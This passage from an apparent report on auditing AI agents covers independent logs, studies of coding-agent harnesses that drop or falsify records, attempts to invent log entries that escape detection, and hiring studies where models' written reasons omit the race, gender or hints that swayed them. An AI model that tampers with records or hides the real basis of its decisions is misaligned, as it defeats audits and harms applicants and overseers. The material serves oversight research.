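So far, the question has been who wrote the records and whether any are missing. As Brandes points out, this leaves open what the record of each decision should contain. Janssen answers part of that by requiring a record to give the legal category of the events and the relation between them. His reasoning resembles the argument about the two Marches, since he counts a question as answerable only if the content of the record determines the answer.

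P-7 needs both a category and a relation. The category is "external". An address at the firm's own domain may belong to a contractor, or to a mailing list with outsiders on it, so a reviewer whose log contains only the address has to guess whether the email was external. The relation links a grant to the email it authorizes. In state D, the correlation identifier would have recorded that link.

The two agents in Janssen's information-barrier example might work for a bank. Agent A reads documents about a planned transaction in a store called the deal room, and agent B can message traders. The bank must keep what A reads there from reaching those traders. Suppose A reads a document at 10:02 and B sends a message at 10:05.

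Access controls can't detect a breach, because they check one agent and one action at a time and each action is allowed. Software that monitors a single agent's run covers only half of the path. A log of both agents shows the two events three minutes apart, which is suspicious but doesn't prove a breach. To settle whether one occurred, the record must mark the deal room as confidential and the trading desk as off limits, and it must trace the content of B's message back to its sources. Without the markings, the reviewer might learn that B quoted a document but not that the document was confidential. She would still know only that A read something confidential and B sent a message if the record lacked the tracing.

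Even this depends on what the bank means by a barrier. Under a strict definition, called noninterference, the barrier holds only if B's messages would have been the same whatever the deal room contained. A log generally cannot establish that, because it records only what happened with the contents the deal room actually had. The practical alternative is to label data from the deal room and track the label. Janssen concedes that the label can disappear when a model summarises a document, when a tool's workings are hidden, or when a person reads one screen and types into another. Agents built on language models summarise constantly, so labels could be lost in a large share of the cases a bank would worry about.

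The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a record can have every category and relation filled in and still be false or incomplete. The criterion also doesn't apply to questions about patterns, such as whether a system discriminates.

In Janssen's planned experiment, three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would get a bare log, another would get the log and a graph of where data came from, and the third would get both categories and relations. Panellists could answer "cannot determine". If the panel with the bare log did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, he would accept that his criterion was false or trivial. That could happen if experts fill the gaps from context, which the theoretical argument cannot rule out. He had not recruited the panels as of the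 July 2026 version of his report.

### When the independent writer fails

The email verdicts depend on accurate and honest independent writers. Mistakes are the most ordinary way for this to fail. Suppose a person approved all 240 emails in March, but the server fails to log one approval in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the 240 is missing is

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

so a firm that kept its promise would have about a one-in-five chance of a false "contradicted", because a single unmatched email is enough. A reviewer who finds one should therefore check the server for faults before she announces a verdict. Mistakes at the gateway have the opposite effect, since a delivery that it fails to log may be the one that nobody approved.

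A record can also be accurate but cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a verification provider that observed 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of those, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. A hash of truncated content is correct only for the part that was read. If a mail gateway had the same limit, two large attachments that differed only past that limit would get the same hash, and approval for one would appear to cover the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the writer excluded and why.

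Collusion is harder to deal with. Zhao and colleagues treat the gateway and the server as independent because different teams run them, which may be good enough for the firm's internal auditor. But an outside reviewer is auditing the whole firm, so the gateway's log is one more record the firm wrote about itself. If a manager told both teams to delete their records of an email, the two logs would still agree. The firm could remove any violation this way from every record the reviewer can see, so by the argument about coverage she could never call the claim supported.

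Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade independence from 0 to 3. On their scale for who controls an auditor, a second team in the same reporting line ranks just above self-review. The top grade requires someone other than the audited party to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have enforceable rights of access. They also grade how few technical components an AI auditor shares with the system it audits and how much tampering the evidence can withstand. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so strong cryptography can't compensate for an auditor whom the firm controls. The scheme still assumes that the outside witness is not compromised and that the parties don't collude in ways the grades don't cover.

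The recipient of an external email is a witness outside the firm. A reviewer could ask some of the firm's customers which emails they received from the agent and look for each one in the gateway's log. This would expose a deleted entry if she asked that email's recipient, but she can't ask recipients she doesn't know about. When a firm's agent runs on another company's model, that company may also hold copies of the agent's exchanges with the model. Dai and colleagues used such copies as additional evidence for coding agents.

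The agent might also bypass the gateway, for example through a webmail account or a file-sharing site. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of AI agents do, puts recorders at the points where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence, so removing one leaves a gap. But this only works where there is a recorder, so the design depends on nothing important happening elsewhere. To support a claim about *every* external email, the firm needs evidence that the agent could not bypass the gateway, such as network rules that block all other connections. The reviewer also needs to know that those rules were in force throughout March, not only on the day she visited.

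Nobody has yet shown how well reviewers would apply the method to a real agent's records. Zhao and colleagues suggest a test that starts with complete records containing known violations. The testers would delete fields, entries or the whole independent record, and re-sign the shortened log. They would count correct verdicts, including correct uses of "undecidable", and false contradictions, and measure how long each check takes.

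### Cost and privacy

Keeping a second record costs money and means storing more information about people. Nian and colleagues reply that firms can design records better, for instance by logging only what a policy requires, removing or encrypting sensitive details, and storing hashes instead of content. They also report that a tool that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens and writes a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action over 1,000 actions. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

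That answers a worry about delay, although members of the same group built the tool and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. It doesn't cover the staff who must match emails to grants and investigate those that don't match, or the storage needed. In one set of runs, the second record that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough without repeated copies.

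To protect privacy, Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can see them and for how long. For P-7, the gateway could keep the sender, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, without storing the document again. That would work well for invoices. But if a clinic's agent emails test results, the list of recipients alone reveals who the patients are, and another team or company now holds a copy of it. If the clinic sends one of five standard letters with no personal details in them, anyone who has the five letters can also use the hash to find out which one a patient received.

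Nian and colleagues say they have not established which privacy protections would leave a record detailed enough for an audit. Zhao and colleagues exclude privacy and data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than necessary) from the scope of their paper. The clinic would have to decide for itself how long to keep the list of patients its agent had emailed. After it deleted the list, a reviewer could not check the claim for the period the list covered.

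## Checking coding agents' records against an independent one

Zhao and colleagues used an invented firm to show that a log written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing. Dai and colleagues studied the problem with real agents in *Hearsay*, named after the legal rule that a party can't prove something by citing its own out-of-court statement. They falsified some of the agents' records, asked language models and people to read the records, and compared the records with a second one that the agents' own software did not write. The study is a preprint from September 2026, extended with further runs in November, and has not completed peer review.

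### What sixteen harnesses keep

The agents in the study fix bugs in computer programs. A language model only produces text, so it needs a *harness*, a program that sends it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. The harness also writes the record of each run. If somebody later disputes what the agent did, that record may be the only evidence.

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen coding-agent harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see whether an outsider could detect tampering with the record without having to trust the harness. None kept a record that allowed this. Three kept a lasting audit log, but a reader would have to trust the harness that wrote it, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. The projects did better on nine other properties, such as automated tests, that mainly help the people running the agent,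 averaging 71%.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, did the scoring, reading the code three times for each property. It had to quote the lines that supported its verdict. A model from another company also found no record that an outsider could check. Human annotators did not recheck the scores for tamper-evident records. They rechecked 33 of the other scores and agreed with 26 (79%), slightly below the researchers' 80% target. The sample leaves out harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were almost inactive.

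According to Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026), commercial monitoring tools have the same weakness because they collect data from the agent's own process or the company running it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for logs that reveal tampering, but it assigns logging to the agent's developers, the companies that deploy it and whoever coordinates several agents.

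### Requests that disappeared from the record

One harness, SWE-agent, omitted information from its records without being instructed to. To run a command or open a file, a model sends the harness a *tool call*. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, SWE-agent rejects them and prompts the model again, but it doesn't save the rejected calls. It also rejects calls that contain a setting it doesn't accept, and doesn't save those either.

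In 28 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 had arrived together with others and 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two. The model received error messages about the refusals, but someone reading the record later would not know the refusals had happened.

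The frequency depends on the model, because some models send several calls at once more often than others. Dai and colleagues examined 395 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 in which a missing or mislabelled entry could mislead a reader. Of those 33, 31 came from SWE-agent.

Nobody seems to have intended this, and a refused request to open two files at once is harmless. But a reviewer often needs to know what an agent tried to do and was stopped from doing. In the earlier example from Nian and colleagues, an agent rewrote an email after a policy check had blocked it. A harness that drops refused requests would record only the second attempt.

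### The runs and their readers

The main experiment used five of the sixteen harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each worked on fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, using small new programs and made-up data. In one, a "dry run" option that should only preview changes made them instead. The other six tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems.

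The researchers ran every task twice on each harness, with a seven-minute limit per run. That gave 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. They then did another 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. They later ran GPT-5.5 on the other two.

Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro read the records. Each model had to reconstruct the steps of the run, name the fault and say whether the agent had fixed it, quoting passages as evidence. In separate sessions, the models judged whether somebody had altered a record. Along with the harness's record, they received two files from the researchers: the failing test's output from before the run and a list of the final changes to the code.

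A program then classified each quoted passage by who wrote it:

- the agent's own words, such as "All checks pass"
- output that the harness recorded, such as the text printed by a test
- material that the harness did not write, which at this stage meant the two added files

Output that the harness records is better evidence than the agent's own account, but the reader still gets it through the harness. Only the two added files were independent of the harness.

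For the test on altered records, a script made 115 falsified copies by deleting, rewriting or inventing an entry. The researchers kept improving the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the falsified copy side by side, picked out the falsified one only 57.5% of the time.

Thirty-three acquaintances of the researchers also took part in the study and received a drink as thanks. Five of them read one record for each of the fourteen tasks and tried to name the fault, and twenty others looked for alterations.

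### Naming the fault without proving it

| Percentages, runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17 | 14 | 3 | not tested |
| Named the fault from the record and the two added files | 91 | 74 | 81 | 79 |
| Quoted passages that the reader claimed were more than the agent's word | 87 | 96 | 94 | not reported |
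| Quoted passages that really were | 69 | 41 | 48 | not reported |
| Quoted passages that the harness did not write | 22 | 16 | 16 | 56 |
| Falsified records noticed | 49 | 85 | 49 | 37 |
| Honest records wrongly flagged | 5 | 42 | 20 | 10 |

The records were useful for diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 17% of runs with only the final code, 64% with the added files alone, and 91% with the added files and the harness's record. The models were less successful at reconstructing the run. They typically recovered only 33% to 40% of the actions on the task's files, although they seldom invented any.

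The accuracy figures depend on the grading. Three models graded each answer, and the table uses the majority verdict. Under the strictest grader alone, the readers' accuracy would have been 72%, 49% and 59%. In a sample of 25 answers based on the record, human graders accepted 12, while the model graders accepted 18. The researchers adopted the majority rule after seeing the grades.

All three models overrated their evidence. Gemini rated 96% of the passages it quoted as more than the agent's word, but the program's classification put the figure at 41%. People who checked 100 of the program's labels agreed with 82. When they disagreed about whether a passage was only the agent's word, they were mostly stricter than the program.

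People relied more on outside material than the models did, and 56% of their quotations came from the list of final code changes. This is not directly comparable with the models' figure, because people had to quote five passages about the fault, while the models also quoted passages to support their reconstruction of the run.

Gemini noticed by far the most falsified records, but it also flagged many honest ones. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, of which 50 are false. At the rates in the table, Gemini would flag about 43 of the false records and 396 honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag 24 false records and about 50 honest ones. People would flag 18 false records and 91 honest ones. In all three cases, most of the flagged records would be honest.

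The researchers caused some of Gemini's false alarms by replacing repeated text with placeholders to make long records fit. This raised its false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points, but Gemini would be a poor detector even without those extra false alarms.

### A hash chain that verified every false record

The script altered copies after a run finished. A hash chain can expose this if an outsider holds a hash of the original. A harness that writes a false record from the beginning is harder to detect.

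To test it, Dai and colleagues modified aider and did 28 more runs. In 14, aider left the model's first reply out of the record. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and that they had all passed. Aider's hash chain verified on all 28 runs because it protected the record as aider had written it.

Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph from all 14 records that contained it, but always labelled it as the agent's own account. When the researchers asked directly whether each record was faithful, it rejected all 14, but it also rejected 5 of 13 honest records and flagged only 7 of the 14 in which a reply was missing. DeepSeek rejected most of the honest records. Neither model could reliably distinguish a record with a missing reply from an honest one, since the omission leaves nothing suspicious in the text.

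### Writing the second record

The researchers made the second record at two connections that the harness has to use, one to the model and one to the computer it works on. This record does not depend on anyone noticing that something looks odd.

1. A relay program between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. The closed test environment, or *sandbox*, logs each program that the harness starts and each file that it changes.
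3. Both streams go into a table that accepts new rows but doesn't let the programs writing to it change or delete old ones. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
4. Another program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so any later edit will differ from the copy.

The comparison breaks both records into small units, such as one reply from the model, one tool call or one piece of output sent to the model. If *I* is the set of units in the independent record and *H* is the set in the harness's record, then

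left out by the harness = units in *I* but not in *H*

added by the harness = units in *H* but not in *I*

In a hypothetical example, the model issues a command to run the tests, and the sandbox returns "2 failed". The harness records "0 failed". Searching the harness's record for each unit of the independent record shows that "2 failed" is missing. Searching in the other direction shows that "0 failed" has no source. A rewritten entry can therefore show up in both searches, while a deleted entry shows up only in the first and an invented entry only in the second.

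In the 28 falsified aider runs, the first search found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented paragraphs. The first search also found SWE-agent's dropped tool calls when the researchers ran it on unaltered records.

The searches need a separate rule for each harness, because each harness stores its record in a different format. They also need exemptions for text that a harness is allowed to write itself. Without them, many accurate records would seem to contain invented text.

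### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues first tested the comparison on the 115 falsified copies from the main runs, and it reported 98 of them. But they had written the rules using those same runs, and they could compare each falsified copy with its original, which an auditor could not do. The later tests are more informative because each record was checked without reference to an original.

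| Agent's model and harnesses | When the researchers fixed the rules | Falsifications reported | Honest records wrongly flagged as containing additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all five | Before reading the records, except for some exemptions | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the earlier exemptions; 1 of 115 with all of them |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
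| GPT-5.5, the other two | Before the runs | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek runs are called *held-out* runs because the researchers had not used their records to write the matching rules. The comparison found 43 of 44 deletions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions. But with only the exemptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 honest records, or about a third. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness had recorded some final output that it never needed to send to the model. The researchers had already exempted this for one harness. After they extended the exemption to two more and corrected a rule for aider, only one false alarm remained.

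This is a good reason not to rely on the figure of 1 in 115. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers therefore published the rules and exemptions in their repository before the first run. The comparison then flagged none of the 84 honest records as containing additions. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls. If the 84 runs were independent, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

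Rules too lax to flag anything would also produce no false alarms. To check for this, Dai and colleagues compared 199 honest records with the independent record of a *different* run, and the rules flagged all 199.

The results for the two remaining harnesses, opencode and cline, were slightly messier. The count of 52 out of 56 uses a corrected way of reading opencode's database. The scoring script the researchers had committed to beforehand could not read it properly and found only three of the eight deletions, which would lower the total to 47. The comparison also reported missing text in six honest cline records because cline had shortened some long files when it saved them.

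The GPT-5.5 results show that the rules still work when the agent uses a new model, but not that they work for a new harness, because the researchers had already worked with all five formats. Of the 37 early false alarms, 27 came from SWE-agent, the only harness for which they had not written a rule during the main runs. An auditor who meets an unfamiliar harness would probably first have to study a batch of records that there was some reason to believe were honest.

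Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the independent record and asked it to invent entries that would escape detection. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but another 35 exploited a single gap in the matching rule. The researchers closed the gap after the first of two rounds, and the repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second. But it also flagged 2 of 21 honest cline records that the original version had passed.

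### When the model receives the same lie

A harness can also send the model false information. If it reports to the model that a failed test passed and writes the same thing in its own record, the relay program copies the false message, so the two records match.

The researchers arranged this on fourteen runs by changing the test result before it reached either the model or the record. Eleven of the runs had a failed result to change, and all eleven showed up in the sandbox's log. The log included each program's *exit code*, the number a program returns when it finishes. A test program that finds a failure returns a number other than zero, whatever the harness later reports. The check flagged none of the fourteen ordinary runs used for comparison.

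The model often fixed the fault anyway, but in two runs it did not. From the harness's record alone, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged that both faults remained. When it also received the independent record, it wrongly reported that the agent had fixed them. The independent record also contained the false message, and Sonnet presumably treated the repetition as confirmation. Two runs are too few to establish how often this would happen, but they show a risk in giving a reviewer more evidence without explaining where each part came from.

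In the main experiment, giving readers the independent record hardly changed how often they named the fault. They did quote more material that the harness had not written, with increases of 12 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 points for each of the other two. Nobody asked these readers to look for falsified records using the independent record, so the study doesn't show whether it would have helped.

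The comparison can miss events because the independent record contains nothing that bypasses both points, and the sandbox may log that a program ran without keeping what it printed. The method also fails if the harness can reach the model by another route or write to the independent record itself. The researchers prevented both in the GPT-5.5 runs by blocking other network connections and giving the two writers separate accounts. In the main runs, they assumed the harness would do neither.

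### If the operator is the audited party

The second record is independent of the harness, but the *operator*, the party that runs the sandbox, controls both. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, which is reasonable for a company checking whether its software keeps accurate records. An outside reviewer who suspects the company can't rely on that assumption, because the company could rewrite the independent record as well. She is in the same position as a reviewer whose mail gateway log comes from the firm under review.

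The model provider may also have a copy of each model call, since it receives the requests and produces the replies, and the operator can't change that copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Each was identical to the copy in the independent record, and using the provider's copies led to the same findings on every run. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls, but all of those matched too.

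The researchers retrieved the first set within 24 hours, but a reviewer who arrives months later may find nothing. OpenAI says that it normally removes content sent through its programming interface within 30 days, and Anthropic does the same, with exceptions such as legal requirements. Some business customers have *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and replies. OpenAI ignores any request from these customers' software to store a conversation. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its hosted agent service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. The audited party may therefore be able to erase the reviewer's best evidence.

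Customers have good reasons to want deletion, particularly if the prompts contain medical or financial details. Anthropic tried keeping such data for 30 days even for zero-retention customers, but CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that it dropped the requirement after businesses objected. A company that expects disputes could ask the provider to keep only hashes of the exchanges, but the company would then have to keep the text so that the reviewer could check it against the hashes.

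A provider's copy also covers only what passed between the harness and the model. If the harness sent the model a false report that a test had passed, the provider's copy contains the same false report. There may be no outside provider if the company runs the model on its own machines. If the provider is under review, its copy is not independent.

Figuera proposes that when an agent's action reaches another organisation, the receiving service should write the evidence. If an agent asks a payment service to send money, for example, the service would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the service's signature. But the log would have no receipts from services that don't take part, and a service that colludes with the operator can issue false ones. Figuera admits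 that services currently have no reason to adopt the system.

### From coding tasks to a benefit refusal

The study's coding tasks were unusually easy to record. They took minutes, every important action happened on one computer, and each had a test that either passed or failed. An institutional decision may take months and involve several offices, and there is seldom a comparable test to check the official account against.

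The method could still help with the parts that an agent carries out. Suppose the housing agency uses one to collect a claimant's payslips, calculate her average income and draft a decision. An independent record might show that the agent opened the payslips for March and April but not the one for May, although the file lists all three. It might also contain an earlier draft that recommended paying the claim. Nobody could find these serious omissions by reading the agency's file.

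The official who receives the draft is much harder to record. She may think about it for ten minutes, ask a colleague in the corridor how strict the rule is, or sign because her manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday. None of this passes through a point where software can copy it. The agency could log what she opened and when she signed, but the log would not show why she agreed.

Several people at a meeting could each keep notes, but their notes won't match word for word. If the minutes read "concerns noted" and one member's notes read "I voted against", somebody has to judge whether they conflict. The study's good results came from exact matching, and it did not test how well people or models could judge such conflicts.

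An institution could make more of its decisions recordable, for example by having committee members vote through a system that an outside company runs. Comparing the minutes with that system's record would expose any that misreported a dissenting vote as agreement. The system would not capture discussions before the meeting, and members might have more of them once they knew it recorded the formal vote.

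Even when a model does all the work, the independent record can confirm only that the model wrote particular words at a particular time. If the model writes "I recommended refusal because the payslips exceed the limit", and both records contain that sentence, a reviewer knows that the model gave this reason, but not whether it would have recommended refusal even if the payslips had been within the limit.

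## Hiring recommendations by language models: whether the written reasons are the real ones

A reviewer can test whether a model's stated reason mattered by changing the input and running the model again. Researchers have long tested human recruiters this way, by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the same kind of test on language models that screen applicants and can write a reason for each recommendation.

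### Changing the name on a résumé

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real information technology résumés and gave them names and pronouns that suggested the applicant was Black or White and male or female. They asked eight models whether to interview each applicant, and every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. Four of the models were commercial (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet). Anyone can download the other four, three from Google's Gemma family and one from Mistral. All of these companies have since released newer models.

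With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work. In the four downloadable models, interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the employer's name, the job's location and text from its public careers page. With Meta's page, the gap for Mistral's model grew from 2 to 11 points. Gaps across the study reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over White applicants and women over men. In the commercial models, the gaps persisted when the researchers cut the passages on diversity from Meta's page.

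Asking for reasons also changed the decisions. Three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to write a short reason first. The gaps returned when the prompt also restricted interviews to the top 10% of applicants. A reviewer therefore has to test the prompt that the employer used.

Where the commercial models had a clear gap, Karvonen and Marks searched their written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained to reason at length before answering. It recommended Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decisions on 63 résumés changed when the name or pronouns changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

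A further experiment suggests that race and gender themselves caused the gaps. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks found the part of the activations that varied with race and gender. When they set that part to a neutral value in the downloadable models, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5.

### One applicant, two names

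Karvonen and Marks published Claude 4 Sonnet's full replies to two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name and pronouns. The applicant has a degree in electrical engineering, about 20 years in IT and a military background, and is competing with about 200 others for 20 interviews at Meta.

| | Tamika Williams (she/her) | Todd Baker (he/him) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Interview | Reject |
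| Government and military career | A concern, but the core skills are "transferable" | A reason to reject |
| Résumé format | "Some format issues", outweighed by experience | "Outdated", a reason to reject |
| Modern technology | May not match Meta's needs perfectly | Lack of experience at a modern tech company, a reason to reject |
| Race or gender | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A recruiter who saw only one of these replies would have little reason to doubt it, but someone who read both would see that the same weaknesses are described as minor in one and decisive in the other.

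This pair changes both race and gender, so it cannot show which of them mattered. It also has only one reply per name, and a language model may give different replies to the same question. The Bayreuth court ordered a similar comparison from Schufa, but a scoring formula should give the same score every time. To change only race, a reviewer could replace "Todd Baker" with a name more common among Black men and keep "he/him" and every other line of the résumé. The reviewer could then run each version many times.

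Suppose the model rejects Baker in 700 of 1,000 runs and the man with the other name in 550. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use such figures to calculate the smallest share of answers that the attribute must have influenced:

(0.70 − 0.55) / 0.70 ≈ 21%

So Baker's name influenced at least 150 of his 700 rejections, assuming the rest of the application would lead to rejection no more often with his name than with the other. The true number may be higher, because his name may also have contributed to rejections that would have happened anyway. If only 10 of the 700 replies mention race, then at least 140 of the rejections influenced by his name don't mention it.

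But an employer would have run the model on Baker once. The test shows that his name tends to count against him, but not whether it did in the reply he received.

### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender, but a reviewer may not know which attributes to suspect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore had a language model read 30 applications and propose attributes that might affect a decision. Their software then wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of a proposed attribute and one with less, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. They called an attribute unmentioned if the deciding model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the replies where the decision changed.

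The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, gender affected the decisions of five models and a Black-sounding name affected those of five, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the models' written reasons mentioned neither factor. One model also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. In a loan case, adding one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In one reply, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the other it described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit.

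To see how much the method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain attributes. The method caught 34 of 40 such cases. It cannot catch an attribute that no person or model has proposed.

The written reasons did mention many other influential factors, such as where an applicant lived. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned race and gender, though in one loan case it did so only to call an applicant's background irrelevant. That claim needs testing as much as leaving a factor out does, because a model can call a factor irrelevant and still give a different answer when that factor changes.

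The direction of the effect also depends on the system, so an employer can't defend one system with results from another. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when reading Japanese résumés. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which software that retrieves résumés by their similarity to a job description favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

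### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers at Anthropic found similar omissions in 2025 with a simpler experiment. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions and added a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, but its written reasoning often didn't mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran similar tests on twelve models, which acknowledged the hints they used in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

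Hints like these are so easy that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its 131 hints included puzzles and calculations that the models could solve only by writing out the steps. The main questions were maths problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. In 21,272 runs with hints that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint.

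This is strong evidence that written reasoning can be informative, but the standard was lenient. A reply passed if it showed the main steps, even if the model falsely claimed that the numbers had come from a dream. When METR required the models to admit using the clue, they did so unreliably, even on hard clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently.

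Newer models follow the same pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested eleven in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer, without saying why, 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the increase was only 3 points. When using the hint required a calculation, no model's increase exceeded about 5 points. The models may have been unable to solve those hints or less inclined to use them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

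A reviewer can't safely trust written reasoning just because the task was hard. Bürger and colleagues gave medical cases to models from the Qwen and Gemma families and looked at those where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and this influence almost never appeared in the reasoning. Sex can be medically relevant, so the influence may have been proper, but a reader of the reasoning would not have known about it.

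Their explanation is that a task can require written reasoning for some factors but not others. A model might need to write out the conversion of a laboratory value, while the patient's sex could change its answer without any written step. METR's clues were different because working out the clue was the hard part of the task.

Hiring looks more like the medical case. Comparing a 20-year career with a job description may take several written steps, but a name can affect the decision without appearing in any of them. Measures of whether the reasoning looks complete may not reveal that influence. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored well on hard tasks. The reasoning for Baker's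 rejection might score well too, since a person could read it and reach "No" without considering his name.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning unfaithful. That seems right, and Baker's military career may really have counted against him. But he needs to know whether it would have counted as much if he had a different name, and his reply doesn't contain that information. He may not even get the full reasoning, because several AI companies now show customers only a summary.

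### What it takes to run a decision again

A swap test on a past decision requires the system as it was on the day. For Baker's application, the employer would need to have stored:

- the exact input, including the employer's standing instructions to the model and the résumé text as the model received it
- any documents that the software retrieved, such as the careers page
- the exact version of the model, since a product name can cover several
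- the settings, such as the maximum length of the answer and the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into it
- the *random seed*, a number from which the software generates that randomness
- the surrounding software, which assembles the prompt, may shorten a long résumé, and converts the reply into a recommendation

The careers page matters because adding such a page to the prompt created the gap in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. A reviewer who reran the case without the page might wrongly clear the system.

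Even with everything on the list, the second answer may differ from the first. A model writes one *token* at a time, meaning a word or part of a word. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software commonly picks the token with the highest value of

score + temperature × random number

The seed fixes the random numbers. At temperature zero the model uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model in 2025 and got 80 different outputs.

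The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each result. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. But it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, explains that the order changes with the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' requests can therefore alter the last digits of Baker's scores. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then change too.

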